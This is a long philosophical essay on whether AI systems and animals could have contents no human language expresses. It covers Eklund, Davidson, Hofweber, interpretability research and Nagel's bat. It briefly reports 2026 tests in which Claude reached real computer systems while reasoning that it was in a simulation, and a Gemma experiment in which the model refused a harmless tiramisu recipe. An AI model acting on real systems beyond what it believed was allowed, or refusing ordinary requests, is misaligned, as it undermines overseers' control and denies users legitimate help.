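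Even then, people would know that the system was sorting cases into those that have some feature and those that don't. They might not know even that much about an AI that makes maps. Suppose its designers let it improve its own methods, and it begins to merge distances with dates and political relations, and to use symbols that have meaning only in relation to all the others. People might eventually be unable to recognise the result as a map.

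Familiar words do not guarantee familiar content either. If a system that assesses borrowers prints "Lucie is high risk", its output may not mean that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the English sentences of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, might express something quite unlike statements, such as constraints on probabilities, if they express anything at all.

### Eklund's three grades

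The philosopher Matti Eklund sorts such cases by how far they depart from familiar languages. The mildest involve strange predicates, such as "grue", which Nelson Goodman invented. As Eklund explains in *AI and Alien Languages*, a thing is grue if it is green and observed before some future time t, or blue and not observed before t. A speaker with a simple word for this would class an emerald examined today with a sapphire that nobody digs up until after t. Some predicates might be so strange that people could never learn to use them.

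Eklund does not think such predicates make a language alien, since they do the same job in a sentence as "green". In a handout, *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024), he calls one language alien relative to another only if it has extra kinds of resources, not just extra words. The Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges made up a language that has no noun for the moon but has a verb, "to moon", so "the moon rose above the river" becomes "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". This language does not qualify as alien because, as Eklund points out in IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, verbs are still a familiar category.

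A more radical case would be a language whose sentences have parts from unfamiliar logical categories. In "Fido barks", a name picks out a dog and a predicate says something about him. The parts of an alien sentence might do neither. In *Truth and Predication* (2005), Davidson held that no one can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication. Eklund replies that this may be true of the languages people know, but that Davidson gives no reason to think it is true of every possible language.

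The most radical case would be a representation that describes the world, as a statement does, but has no truth conditions, meaning that nothing would make it true or false. This would be much stranger than "ouch", which on some views also lacks truth conditions but isn't meant to describe anything. A bookmaker's odds are a rough analogy, because they can be better or worse without being true. No that-clause could pick out the content of such a representation, since that-clauses pick out propositions.

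### Two tests for a proposed case

Eklund asks two questions about any example of an alien language, because it is easy to invent something that only looks like one. One is whether the example represents anything at all. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the problem with a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, the man answers that rocks get their meanings differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals. Nobody should accept this, because he has not explained how a crystal's position could mean that it's snowing.

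Eklund also asks whether the example is more than superficially strange. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that nothing rules out propositions made up entirely of expressions of one type. "Socrates Plato" might seem to be one, since it consists of two names, but speakers could agree that putting two names side by side means that the things named are identical. "Socrates Plato" would then be a false sentence with an ordinary meaning.

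The same caution applies to AI models. Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle to calculate with dates. The format is unusual, but anyone can state the content, for example that it is Tuesday.

It is less clear what would make a case more than superficially strange. Eklund considers two answers but does not commit himself to either. The first depends on how the speakers think. If they understand "Socrates Plato" by forming a thought with two names and a relation, the strangeness is superficial, but it might not be if they could think in bare pairs of names. The second depends on what propositions are. If every simple proposition consists of objects together with a property or relation, no sentence could express a proposition of an alien kind.

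Eklund also considers whether today's language models might be writing alien sentences that look like English. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, people learn to speak with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Language models learn by general methods, so their sentences might lack the structure of human ones. Eklund raises serious doubts about this argument, because a general learner could still learn the structure English actually has. He finds less reason to expect a familiar structure in a language that such a system developed for itself.

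Eklund believes that alien languages are possible because he finds the arguments against them unpersuasive. No example has convinced him, so his case depends on how good those arguments are.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The best-known argument comes from Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Its shortest form is that any evidence that people cannot interpret some activity in their own language is equally evidence that the activity is not speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but wanted to derive it another way, because this argument comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

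Davidson began with the claim that to assert something, a speaker must have precise beliefs and intentions, including the intention to present herself as believing what she says. He thought it unlikely that anyone could credit a speaker with such complex attitudes without being able to translate her words. It would not help to imagine a chain of languages in which Plutonian translates into Saturnian and Saturnian into English, but Plutonian does not translate into English. A Saturnian might seem to tell us that she is translating Plutonian, but we would then have to wonder whether we had translated *her* correctly.

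Davidson's main argument is about truth. If a language need not be translatable, something else must make it a language, and the answers he examined reduced to the idea that its sentences are largely true. He objected that people do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true without relying on the notion of translation. He drew on the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for German, for example, to imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The words after "if and only if" translate the German sentence, so nobody could supply them for an untranslatable language.

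Davidson allowed that one language may have a simple predicate with no matching predicate in another, as long as the two languages share enough for people to see where the mismatch lies. His argument is therefore compatible with the data-mining system's strange category. It counts against the idea of languages that people cannot translate at all, and against the claim that people could ever find other speakers' concepts *radically* different from their own.

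Cappelen and Dever make two replies. The first is that interpreters might recognise that some creatures have beliefs and desires and sort objects into categories, yet find no human category that matches. This is convincing up to a point, but interpreters who know that much already understand a good deal, so the case is closer to the partial failure that Davidson allowed.

Cappelen and Dever's second reply, which they consider more important, is that Davidson's method works only on creatures with beliefs and desires or something similar, and an AI system might have contents without any of these. A defender of Davidson could answer that without beliefs and desires, the system's outputs mean no more than the rock's crystals do. Cappelen and Dever therefore need another way to show that the outputs have content. They appeal to the purpose of contents, which is partly to let people assess how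 well an agent acts. They imagine an AI that guides the world economy by playing simulated games. They suggest that the contents of its outputs might be probability distributions over sets of strategies, because people could then make sense of judging how well it guides the economy.

Readers can follow this example because Cappelen and Dever describe the AI's contents in English. Davidson would see that as a sign that the contents are not radically alien. He teased the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf for using English to convey sentences of Hopi, a Native American language that Whorf thought too different from English to be calibrated with it. But people may be able to describe a content that they cannot translate. According to Richardson (2026) in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Eklund similarly holds that familiar languages can describe alien structure but only an alien language can present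 it.

This weakens Davidson's argument without refuting it. Describing a system's contents in detail would give people evidence that it had contents, even if they could not translate them. But if they could neither translate nor describe anything the system produced, it is hard to see what would distinguish the system from the rock.

### Hofweber on facts that nobody can state

In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Thomas Hofweber (2018) starts from the world rather than from other minds, and asks whether there are facts that humans cannot represent in thought or language. He calls such facts ineffable. People might still say true things about an ineffable fact, for example that they cannot state it.

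Hofweber sets aside facts that are out of reach only because life is short, such as the distance between every pair of the roughly 10²⁴ grains of sand on Earth. He also sets aside facts that we can't represent only because we have no name for an object, since a being that knew the fact and had mastered English could lend us a name. A fact is ineffable in the sense that interests him only if such a being could not communicate it to us however hard it tried. The most likely source of such facts is structure. People can say that one thing happened *because* another did, which takes more than a subject and a predicate, and there might be further structures that human minds lack.

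Hofweber's most vivid argument for ineffable facts is an analogy. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Some other creature might be able to represent as much more than humans as humans can than the bee, and it could then list facts that no human can think.

If there are many facts that human language cannot express, it is puzzling that people never run into one. Hofweber compares people to imaginary whole numbers that can think but can only add, subtract and multiply with one another. These operations always give another whole number, so the numbers would naturally conclude that there are no other kinds. They would discover one half only if they learned to divide. Similarly, whenever people can represent an event, they may also be able to represent its cause and explanation, and so never be led to a fact they cannot represent.

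Hofweber then questions the underlying assumption that facts exist independently of us and are what that-clauses refer to. He has defended an alternative view, on which that-clauses do not refer to anything. "I need an assistant" implies "I need something", although there may be no particular person I need. On his account, "something" and "everything" can be used in this way to generalise over the sentences of one's own language. If so, "people can state every fact" sums up a long series of true claims, one for each sentence people could use, with names for any objects they need. The creature in the analogy might then surpass people in many other ways, but it could not represent more facts.

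Hofweber admits that this can look like a trick. He notes that Davidson reached a similar conclusion from a theory of meaning, whereas Hofweber's own argument depends on what people are doing when they talk about propositions. Hofweber's former student Krasimira Filcheva also thinks ineffable facts are the wrong way to frame the issue. In *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations* (2017), she argues that people should not express the idea of limits on human thought in terms of facts or truths at all.

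Even if Hofweber is right that people can state every fact, some contents could still be inexpressible. He counts contents coarsely, so "I am hungry", said by him, and "Hofweber is hungry" state the same fact. But two representations can present the same fact differently, as Clarke and Beck argue about number words and the number sense. An alien mind could likewise represent only facts that people can state and still have contents that people cannot express.

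### The search for alien representations in language models

These arguments concern what is possible. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for actual cases inside large language models. It uses the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept is available.

Proponents of this view suspect that researchers have missed representations with no equivalent in human language because of how they search. A typical study starts from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, collects examples of it, and looks for a matching pattern in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state. This method can only find concepts that people already have. The concepts researchers find may therefore be familiar more because of the method than because of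 what the models contain.

To search more widely, researchers need a way to study a representation before they know what it means. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation, which identifies the representation under study, from interpretation, which describes in human concepts what it represents. Researchers can designate a representation by its coordinates, a label or a test that detects it, as in "the pattern that this test picks out in layer 20". Such a designation lets different laboratories study the same representation, but it gives no information about the representation's content.

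They look for three things in a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts. Changing that structure must change what the model computes or does. And the available interpretation methods must yield only a weak or unstable account of its meaning, even though the structure itself stays stable.

They suggest checking the second of these by strengthening the pattern or replacing it with a suitable baseline, then comparing the effects with those of random changes of the same size. Researchers should also test the effects on new data, because anyone who searches enough patterns and outcomes will find a striking connection by chance.

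Pierucci and colleagues report no experiment and identify no xeno-representation. Their examples are hypothetical, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly covers all four, but the model might be tracking something more exact. They also discuss tests in 2026 in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reached real computer systems while writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. They treat this as evidence of how hard it can be to tell what guides a model's actions, and say explicitly that it is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

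Their evidence from existing systems is more modest. In one project they cite, a neural network learned to arrange odours in a space that also predicted distantly related animals' receptor, brain and behavioural responses to them. This shows that a representation can be useful and in many respects well understood even where ordinary language has few words for what it represents, but not that people lack the concepts, since they can smell the odours and learn to tell them apart.

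Meeting the three criteria would be good evidence that a representation was real and hard to interpret, but not that its content was alien. The labels might keep changing because the labelling method was poor, or because the pattern mixed several ordinary features. Someone might also find the right words later. Beck faced the same difficulty when he argued that researchers had already had enough time to put animals' thoughts into sentences.

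Many of the hypothetical cases would also be alien only in the mildest of Eklund's grades. A feature that is active for some inputs and not others works much like a predicate, so discovering a strange one would be like discovering "grue". Pierucci and colleagues give a less strange example, in which words far apart in a text are more likely to share a spelling feature. They acknowledge that people could describe this regularity completely.

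### Counting descriptions and properties

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people could ever describe. They call any set of internal states a property. For instance, the set of all states in which the refusal pattern is stronger than 0.5 is a property.

A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. People could in principle list all such strings, starting with the shortest, so there are only countably many of them. If a model had infinitely many possible states, its properties would be uncountable, meaning that no list could include them all. To see why, we can match each description with a different state, then define a new property that includes each of these states exactly when the property picked out by its matching description leaves it out. The new property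 differs from every described property in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states, and this argument does not apply to it directly. A system with three units, A, B and C, each on or off, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A property either includes or excludes each of the 8 states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. The table shows three of them, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

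| States with the property (A, B, C) | Description |
|---|---|
| 100, 101, 110, 111 | A is on |
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | An even number of units are on |
| 000, 010, 101 | All are off, or only B is on, or only A and C are on |

The last description just lists the states, and the same method works for all 256 properties. Nothing about this system is indescribable.

In larger systems the lists become impractical. Forty on-off units have 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. Most properties of these states have no description much shorter than a full record of whether each state has the property, which would take up about 137 gigabytes. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that the gap in a finite model is between properties with short descriptions and properties with enormously long ones.

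### Why the count does not reveal alien content

Most of these properties don't affect what a system does. Suppose the three units control a lamp that lights when at least two of them are on. The system then uses one property, "at least two units are on". The property in the last row of the table exists only in the sense that someone can write down the set. Pierucci and colleagues accept this point. Their example is the midpoint between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. This midpoint exists geometrically, but they agree that it matters only if the model uses it.

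They leave open whether the representations a model uses have finite descriptions. The representations used by a real model do. If a later part of the model responds to some property of an earlier part, the model's weights and code specify which states produce the response. The weights and code are therefore a finite description of the property, no longer than the file that stores the model plus a note saying where to look. A network of modest size that read the forty units could not be using a typical one of their properties, because the network would be far too small to specify it. The properties a model uses are therefore far easier to describe than the vast majority of those it could have had.

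Being able to describe a model's internal states doesn't show that people can say what those states represent. Suppose that chemical sensors switch three units on and off, and a lamp lights when at least two units are on. That rule specifies exactly when the lamp lights, but not whether the lamp stands for poison, ripe fruit or something nobody has a word for. Counting sets of internal states therefore doesn't establish whether any state has alien content. A state with a short description can have alien content, and one with a very long description might represent something as ordinary as a chair.

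The same count applies to human brains. Forty nerve cells, each treated as either firing or silent, have as many states and properties as forty units in a computer. If the count showed that language models have contents no human language can express, it would show the same about people, and about a wall with forty light switches. People may well have some contents they cannot put into words, but the arguments for that, such as the one from the number of shades people can distinguish, depend on evidence about what people perceive. A case for alien content in a language model would need similar evidence about what the model represents.

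## Whether a new word can make a foreign concept expressible

Languages gain new words all the time, so the lack of an English word for what a dog or an AI model represents might last only until somebody names the foreign concept and others learn to use the name. Whether this would work depends on what it takes, besides saying the word, for it to have the foreign content.

### "Eudaimonia" and "mass"

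Beck argued from how people learn new terms that unfamiliar content does not explain why animal thoughts are hard to put into words. A student new to "eudaimonia", Aristotle's word for living well, can do little with it, but a scholar who has studied the *Nicomachean Ethics* for a lifetime understands the word and uses it to explain Aristotle's theory. Physics students make similar progress with "mass" and "inertia". Beck concluded that people eventually find precise words for unfamiliar contents, so if animal thoughts were merely unfamiliar, forty years of research should have produced words for them.

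Danón replies that the scholar has come to understand a Greek word, which is not the same as finding modern words that express it. The glosses and footnotes that translators add only describe what it means. Some such words have lacked an exact translation for far longer than forty years. Danón claims only that Beck has given no evidence that translation always succeeds in the end, not that it is impossible.

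The disagreement is partly about which words count as the speaker's own. If "eudaimonia" is still a foreign word when a scholar uses it in an English sentence, Danón is right that English has no expression for Aristotle's concept, but if English has borrowed the word, the scholar can express the concept by using it. The physics student is a harder case for Danón. Before the course, nothing the student could say had the same content as the physicist's "mass", but afterwards the student can express that concept by saying "its mass is two kilograms", without a footnote. A language can therefore come to express something it could previously only describe.

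Both learners, however, borrow a word from people who already use it to express the concept, and can study how those people use it. A dog has no word for bones that its owner could borrow, so someone who wanted a word for the dog's concept would have to coin one.

### Coining a word for whatever they mean

Kevin Richardson, a philosopher at Duke University, calls one way of doing this "piggybacking". Suppose some angels speak a language unlike any human one, and one of them says "flurg". A listener could introduce a new English word, F, for whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything. People can use ordinary names in the same way, calling whoever robbed the grocery store yesterday "Pete the Robber" and discussing him before anyone knows who he is.

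We could likewise let "fidobone" apply to whatever falls under Fido's category for bones. The word would be useful and would pick out the right things, but anyone who learned it this way would think of a fidobone as something Fido classes with bones, and Fido doesn't think of it like that.

Eklund rejects simple piggybacking for a related reason. He grants that F might refer to what the angels represent, but denies that F would represent it in the same way. He is mainly concerned with languages whose sentences have an unfamiliar structure, and F would not show that structure. Similarly, if somebody decides that the letter "A" means the same as "Socrates is wise", both are true in the same circumstances, but only the sentence shows that the fact consists of a thing having a property.

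Richardson answers that whether a symbol shows structure depends on how people read it. They could take the crossbar of the "A" to stand for Socrates and the upside-down V to stand for being wise, with the join between them showing that Socrates is wise. The letter would then show as much structure as the sentence. Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence a homomorphism. A mapping h is a homomorphism if, for any parts a and b,

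h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b)

where ∗ is the way of combining parts in the first system and ∘ is the way of combining them in the second. In this case h takes the crossbar to "Socrates" and the upside-down V to "is wise", so it takes the whole letter to "Socrates is wise". If the angels write ⊙, people could similarly write "CO", with the C corresponding to the dot and the O to the circle.

This mapping is informative for the letter "A" only because readers already know what "Socrates" and "is wise" contribute to a sentence. Pairing C with the dot does not tell anyone what the dot contributes. Richardson admits that he cannot construct a mapping for the logical structure of an alien expression, because he would have to be able to state that structure in his own terms. Instead, he proposes to stipulate that F has a structure that preserves whatever makes the angels' expression revealing. He accepts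 that this may be impossible in practice and argues only that nothing rules it out in principle. Eklund mentions one reason for doubt, without committing to it. If someone stipulates that a new sentence has no structure but means that snow is white, the sentence may only look unstructured. Stipulation may likewise be unable to give F a hidden structure.

Richardson thinks Eklund's objection contains some truth, but about understanding rather than language. On one theory, a listener understands an utterance by knowing what it means. On another, hearing the utterance leads the listener directly to believe or entertain its content. Richardson argues that people could understand an alien language in the first, indirect way, since they could know that F means whatever "flurg" means, but that they probably could not understand it in the second, direct way. He therefore proposes to call a language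 alien if nobody could directly understand all of it without mental resources that familiar languages do not require.

People might already have some of those resources. Richardson gives the example of a language that a listener can understand directly only by forming mental images. If people can understand English without images, such a language would be alien by his definition, even though people do form images.

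The number sense that people share with many animals may be a real case of this kind. Speakers could agree to call a group "octy" if it looks, at a glance, about as numerous as eight berries. With practice, hearing "octy" might bring to mind that rough size instead of the number eight. If the human number sense presents quantities in the same way as a pigeon's, "octy" would then express something a pigeon represents. Beck could object that sizes vary gradually, so a finite list of such words would never cover them all. That would limit which of these contents people could express, but they could still express some. A word for the smell of a bone as a dog perceives it is less promising, because people may have no inner state that presents the smell that way.

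### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever consider two ways of dealing with an AI system whose contents people lack. The first, which they call bridging, is to find a human content that corresponds to the alien one. The human content might be similar to the alien one or overlap with part of it, as a verbal description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows.

When people have no words with the same content as an AI system's outputs, a systematic correspondence between those outputs and human sentences may still help. A person who says "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, whereas "I am in pain" states that she is in pain. A listener who treats every "ouch" as that statement won't get the content exactly right, but will usually know what is going on. To build a similar bridge to an AI system, people would need to know what role its contents play in the system.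 The bridge could make the outputs useful, but it couldn't express them, because the human sentences would still differ from them in content.

The second way, integration, is to acquire the alien contents. Cappelen and Dever return to the data-mining system that finds an unfamiliar factor behind early deaths, and imagine that people coin the word "gloobish" for this factor. They distinguish two ways the word could depend on the system.

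In "semantic deference", a word's dependence on the system is part of its meaning, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Such a word is easy to introduce but achieves little, because it only abbreviates a description of the system. Cappelen and Dever compare it to letting "iliadic" mean whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek. A person who knows no Greek could use the word without knowing what the opening means.

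In "metasemantic deference", the link to the system determines which property the word stands for but is not part of the word's meaning. If the system picks out property P, "gloobish" means P. People do something similar with ordinary words. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet "elm" means elm when they say it, because they use the word in the same way as people who can.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why this might not work with a machine. First, deferring to someone may require regarding them as knowing more about the subject, and an AI system might not have knowledge in the relevant sense. Second, deference may fix the meanings of human words only because of how human languages happen to work. If an alien language gets its contents from its users' causal interactions with one another, people could acquire those contents by interacting with the system for a while.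 But if the contents depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may find them hard or impossible to acquire, because a machine may be unable to take part in such conventions.

Even if deference succeeded in giving an English word the alien content, no English speaker would grasp that content. A doctor who saw the red light could truly say "this patient is gloobish" with no more idea than before of what is wrong with the patient. When someone says "elm" without being able to recognise one, there are botanists who can, but no English speaker would have that kind of expertise about "gloobish".

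### Having a label, using it and thinking with it

The doctor who relies on the red light has a label for the system's concept. If after some years she could identify gloobish patients without the light, she would also be using the label correctly. But she might still be going by a hunch, as pigeons may be when they respond to pictures of trees, and she might be unable to do anything with the category except apply it.

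She would be thinking with the concept if she could combine it with others and reason about the results. For example, she might wonder whether gloobishness runs in families, work out what else should be true of a patient if it does, and be surprised when it isn't. She wouldn't need the word for this, since a doctor who had never heard it could notice the same pattern in her patients and reason about it.

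### New words for language models

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind propose that people and AI models should develop a shared vocabulary. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They mention move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised experts, and may have come from a general concept that no person had.

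Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words partly to discourage researchers from assuming too much. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That name suggests that the unit represents what people mean by sentiment. Researchers would be less likely to assume this if the unit had an invented name. New words can also combine with existing ones, as "house" does in "houseboat". However, they accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, though only at length. Their paper's title therefore overstates their case, which is mostly that new words are convenient and help researchers avoid bias.

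Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers give the new word an embedding and collect prompts that contain the word, each with one preferred response and one rejected response. They then adjust the embedding so that the model favours the preferred responses:

minimise over E_w the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

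Here E_w is the embedding of the new word w, x is a prompt, y_c is the preferred response, y_r is the rejected one, and L is a penalty that falls as the model favours y_c more. Only E_w changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when w is absent.

They tested the method on Gemma, a language model from Google. In the first experiment, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma's responses were never the right length when the test instructions used "ensure", but they were much more often the right length when the instructions used the new word.

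The second experiment taught Gemma a word for variety. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote several different responses to each instruction, and training rewarded Gemma for preferring each response to the one before it. The researchers then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20% after 100 tries. The word made its guesses much more varied and greatly raised this chance.

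In the first two experiments, the model learned a word for a concept a person already had, while the third started with a concept the model already had. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When they then asked for responses that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for responses that were "extremely not" what it meant. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" what the word meant, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest.

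Because the training had not included the negative phrase, this is some evidence that the model can combine the new word with others, but it doesn't show that any person acquired a new concept. A researcher who knows how the word was made can think of it as "whatever Gemma scores highly", which is only a label. After reading some of the responses, she might add that Gemma gives high scores to effusive language and low scores to refusals, but those are familiar terms. To find out whether people had learned to use the word correctly, the researchers would have had to ask them to predict Gemma's scores for new responses.

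### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did test people in their chess study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. They looked for concepts in it that strong players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each grandmaster had won a world title in open classical chess, open blitz or women's classical chess.

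The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, meaning a list of weights that turns each internal state into a single score. They searched for weights that scored the continuations AlphaZero chose higher than those it rejected. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version, reports that they kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it and it contained information missing from human chess games.

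The researchers taught the surviving concepts through puzzles, without giving the concepts new names. The four grandmasters first tried to solve a set of positions on their own. They then saw the moves AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first.

The result suggests that even the best human players can learn something from a program's internal states that they had not learned from human games. It also supports Beck's point that unfamiliar content need not remain inaccessible. But four players are too few to show how reliable the effect is, and their scores might have risen for other reasons, such as getting used to the type of puzzle or picking up some broad fact about AlphaZero's style, like its tendency to give up material for a better position. Schut and colleagues also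 report a case in which the teaching did not work.

The researchers also discarded concepts that another AI system could not learn, so the study does not show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could acquire. The choice of pupils matters too. Hewitt and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best what they can't yet do alone but can do with help. A world champion may be close enough to AlphaZero's level to learn from a few puzzles, while a club player would learn nothing from them.

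AlphaZero's concepts are also about pieces and squares that the grandmasters already knew. At most, they are new ways of classifying familiar positions, which is the mildest kind of alien content. Teaching them successfully is little evidence of whether people could learn a concept from a mind that did not divide the world into objects and properties.

### What would show that someone had acquired the concept

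Solving new puzzles is evidence that a player can use a concept correctly, beyond having a label for it. To find out whether a grandmaster can think with one of AlphaZero's concepts, researchers could start with a comparison group that studies just as many of AlphaZero's moves, but from positions that do not involve the concept. If only the players who had studied the concept improved on its puzzles, familiarity with AlphaZero's style would not explain the difference.

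The researchers could then choose positions where the new concept favours different moves from the familiar ideas closest to it. A player who had only learned to value space over material would choose the wrong moves there. Some positions should be borderline cases, where the concept is only weakly active in AlphaZero. If the player hesitated over the same positions as AlphaZero and made the same kinds of mistakes, this would be better evidence that their concepts match than success in clear cases.

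They should also test whether the player can use the concept in new combinations. They could ask her to prevent her opponent from using it, say how the position would change if a particular bishop were missing, or find a move that satisfies this concept but not another. She could also coin a word for the concept and use it to teach a colleague who had never seen AlphaZero's games. If the colleague then passed the same tests, the word would express a concept for chess players as "mass" does for physicists.

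Two concepts can still agree on every case in the test and differ in how they present things. "Equilateral" and "equiangular" apply to the same triangles but not to the same four-sided figures, since a rhombus has equal sides but not always equal angles. Chess players could run a similar test by starting games with the back-row pieces shuffled. If the player and AlphaZero still classified positions alike, although neither had trained on such games, it would be much less likely that they had been using different concepts that happened to agree in ordinary chess.

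## Whether a description can convey an animal's experience

Testing a grandmaster and a program on new chess positions can show whether they classify things alike, but not what it is like for the grandmaster to see a position that way, or whether it is like anything for the program. The same is true of animals. Suppose a bat using echolocation and a person using sight both represent a moth two metres ahead. Both are wrong if it is a leaf, but few people would expect their experiences to be alike. A boat's fish finder also represents distances by sonar, but it presumably experiences nothing.

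Someone might correctly describe what an animal represents but leave out what its experience is like. Some philosophers doubt that the two can be separated, because they think what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents and how. But even they need to explain how a person could grasp the way sonar presents a moth to a bat.

### Nagel's argument

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) holds that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He assumes that bats have experiences, since they are mammals and he sees no more reason to doubt it of them than of mice or whales.

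Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar. They make high-pitched shrieks, and their brains compare each shriek with its echoes. This lets them judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as people do by sight. Anyone can state these facts in English, and scientists can discover many more. But Nagel sees no reason to think that sonar feels like anything a person can experience or imagine.

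People imagine new experiences by drawing on their own. Someone might imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in her mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. At best, this tells her what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat, whereas Nagel wants to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. He thinks she can't work this out by adding to her own experience or subtracting from it.

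People can form a rough idea of a bat's experience. Nagel accepts that bat sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception, and that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But he thinks each of these experiences also has a specific character that people cannot conceive. He asks anyone who doubts this to imagine intelligent bats or Martians who can't conceive of human experience. They might conclude that human experience has no specific character, and we know they would be wrong.

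Nagel infers that some facts cannot be stated in any human language. People can still have good reason to believe that such facts exist. Someone who counts facts as coarsely as Hofweber does could resist Nagel's inference by saying that the bat and a scientist who studies it grasp the same fact in different ways.

Nagel treats a point of view as a type that many individuals can share, so his argument does not make experience completely private. One person can therefore know what another's headache is like. A point of view can also be shared to different degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and Nagel suggests that someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. He claims that people must take up the bat's point of view, at least partly, even to form an idea of its experience.

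More knowledge of the bat's brain would not help, because experiences differ from other things that scientists explain. Lightning is more than the way it looks, so a Martian without eyes could understand it, and people understand it better when they rely less on its appearance. But someone who wants to understand how lightning looks to people can't set its appearance aside. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how experiences could be physical, not that they aren't physical.

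### Objective phenomenology

Nagel ended his paper by proposing an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts for describing experiences, at least in part, "in a form comprehensible to beings incapable of having those experiences". Researchers could start by trying to explain sight to people blind from birth. Nagel thought that comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use, and that the structure of perception would be easier to convey. He expected any such description to leave something out.

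Readers have often overlooked this proposal. In a later commentary on research into animal consciousness, Nagel complained that he had been misread as saying that people can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He said that discoveries about bats' experiences were exactly the kind of result he had in mind. In the preface to a new edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (2024), he adds that science can include consciousness, but will have to expand to do so.

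The philosopher Andrew Y. Lee develops the proposal by asking which facts about experience anyone could understand. He defines a point of view as a set of capacities for having experiences, and calls a fact objective if someone could understand it from any point of view. Lee argues that purely structural facts about experience are objective, unlike the fact that pain feels like *this*. Examples of structural facts are that one experience is part of another, or that a bat's sonar experiences vary along five dimensions.

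Understanding the fact about the bat requires the concept of experience and mathematical concepts, such as that of a dimension. Any creature that has experiences has the experiential capacities needed to acquire the concept of experience. The mathematical concepts do not depend on any particular sense. People can reason about a space with a trillion dimensions, although presumably none of their experiences has that many.

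Structural facts can also be much more specific than Nagel's rough idea of a bat's experience. Lee imagines an alien species with two kinds of experience. One has exactly the same structure as human colour experience, and the other varies along seven dimensions. People who learned this would know something substantial about both, even if they could not imagine either.

Such facts are harder to find out about a real animal. Lee argues that scientists could know everything physical about a creature, and know that it was conscious, and still wonder whether its experiences varied along one dimension or ten. They need a principle connecting behaviour or brain activity with experience. Experiments on animal colour vision can reveal the structure of experience only if the differences an animal can act on correspond to differences in its experience.

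### How to build a quality space

A quality space is a map of one kind of experience in which more similar experiences are closer together. The standard map of human colours has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can build such a map by asking people whether orange looks more like red or more like green. They can also reward an animal for choosing one colour and then see how often it mistakes another colour for that one. The more often it confuses two colours, the closer together they go on the map.

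*Distribution of dominant wavelengths predicts jackdaw (Corvus monedula) color discrimination performance* reports that jackdaws chose correctly about 80% of the time when two colours were far apart, and did worse as the hues became more alike. But the researchers found that their monitor had not displayed the evenly spaced colours they intended, and the birds' drops in performance mostly matched these irregularities. If they had not measured the screen, they might have concluded that the unevenness was in the birds' colour perception.

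Once researchers have estimated the distances, they look for the space with the fewest dimensions that fits them. The distances must satisfy the triangle inequality,

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

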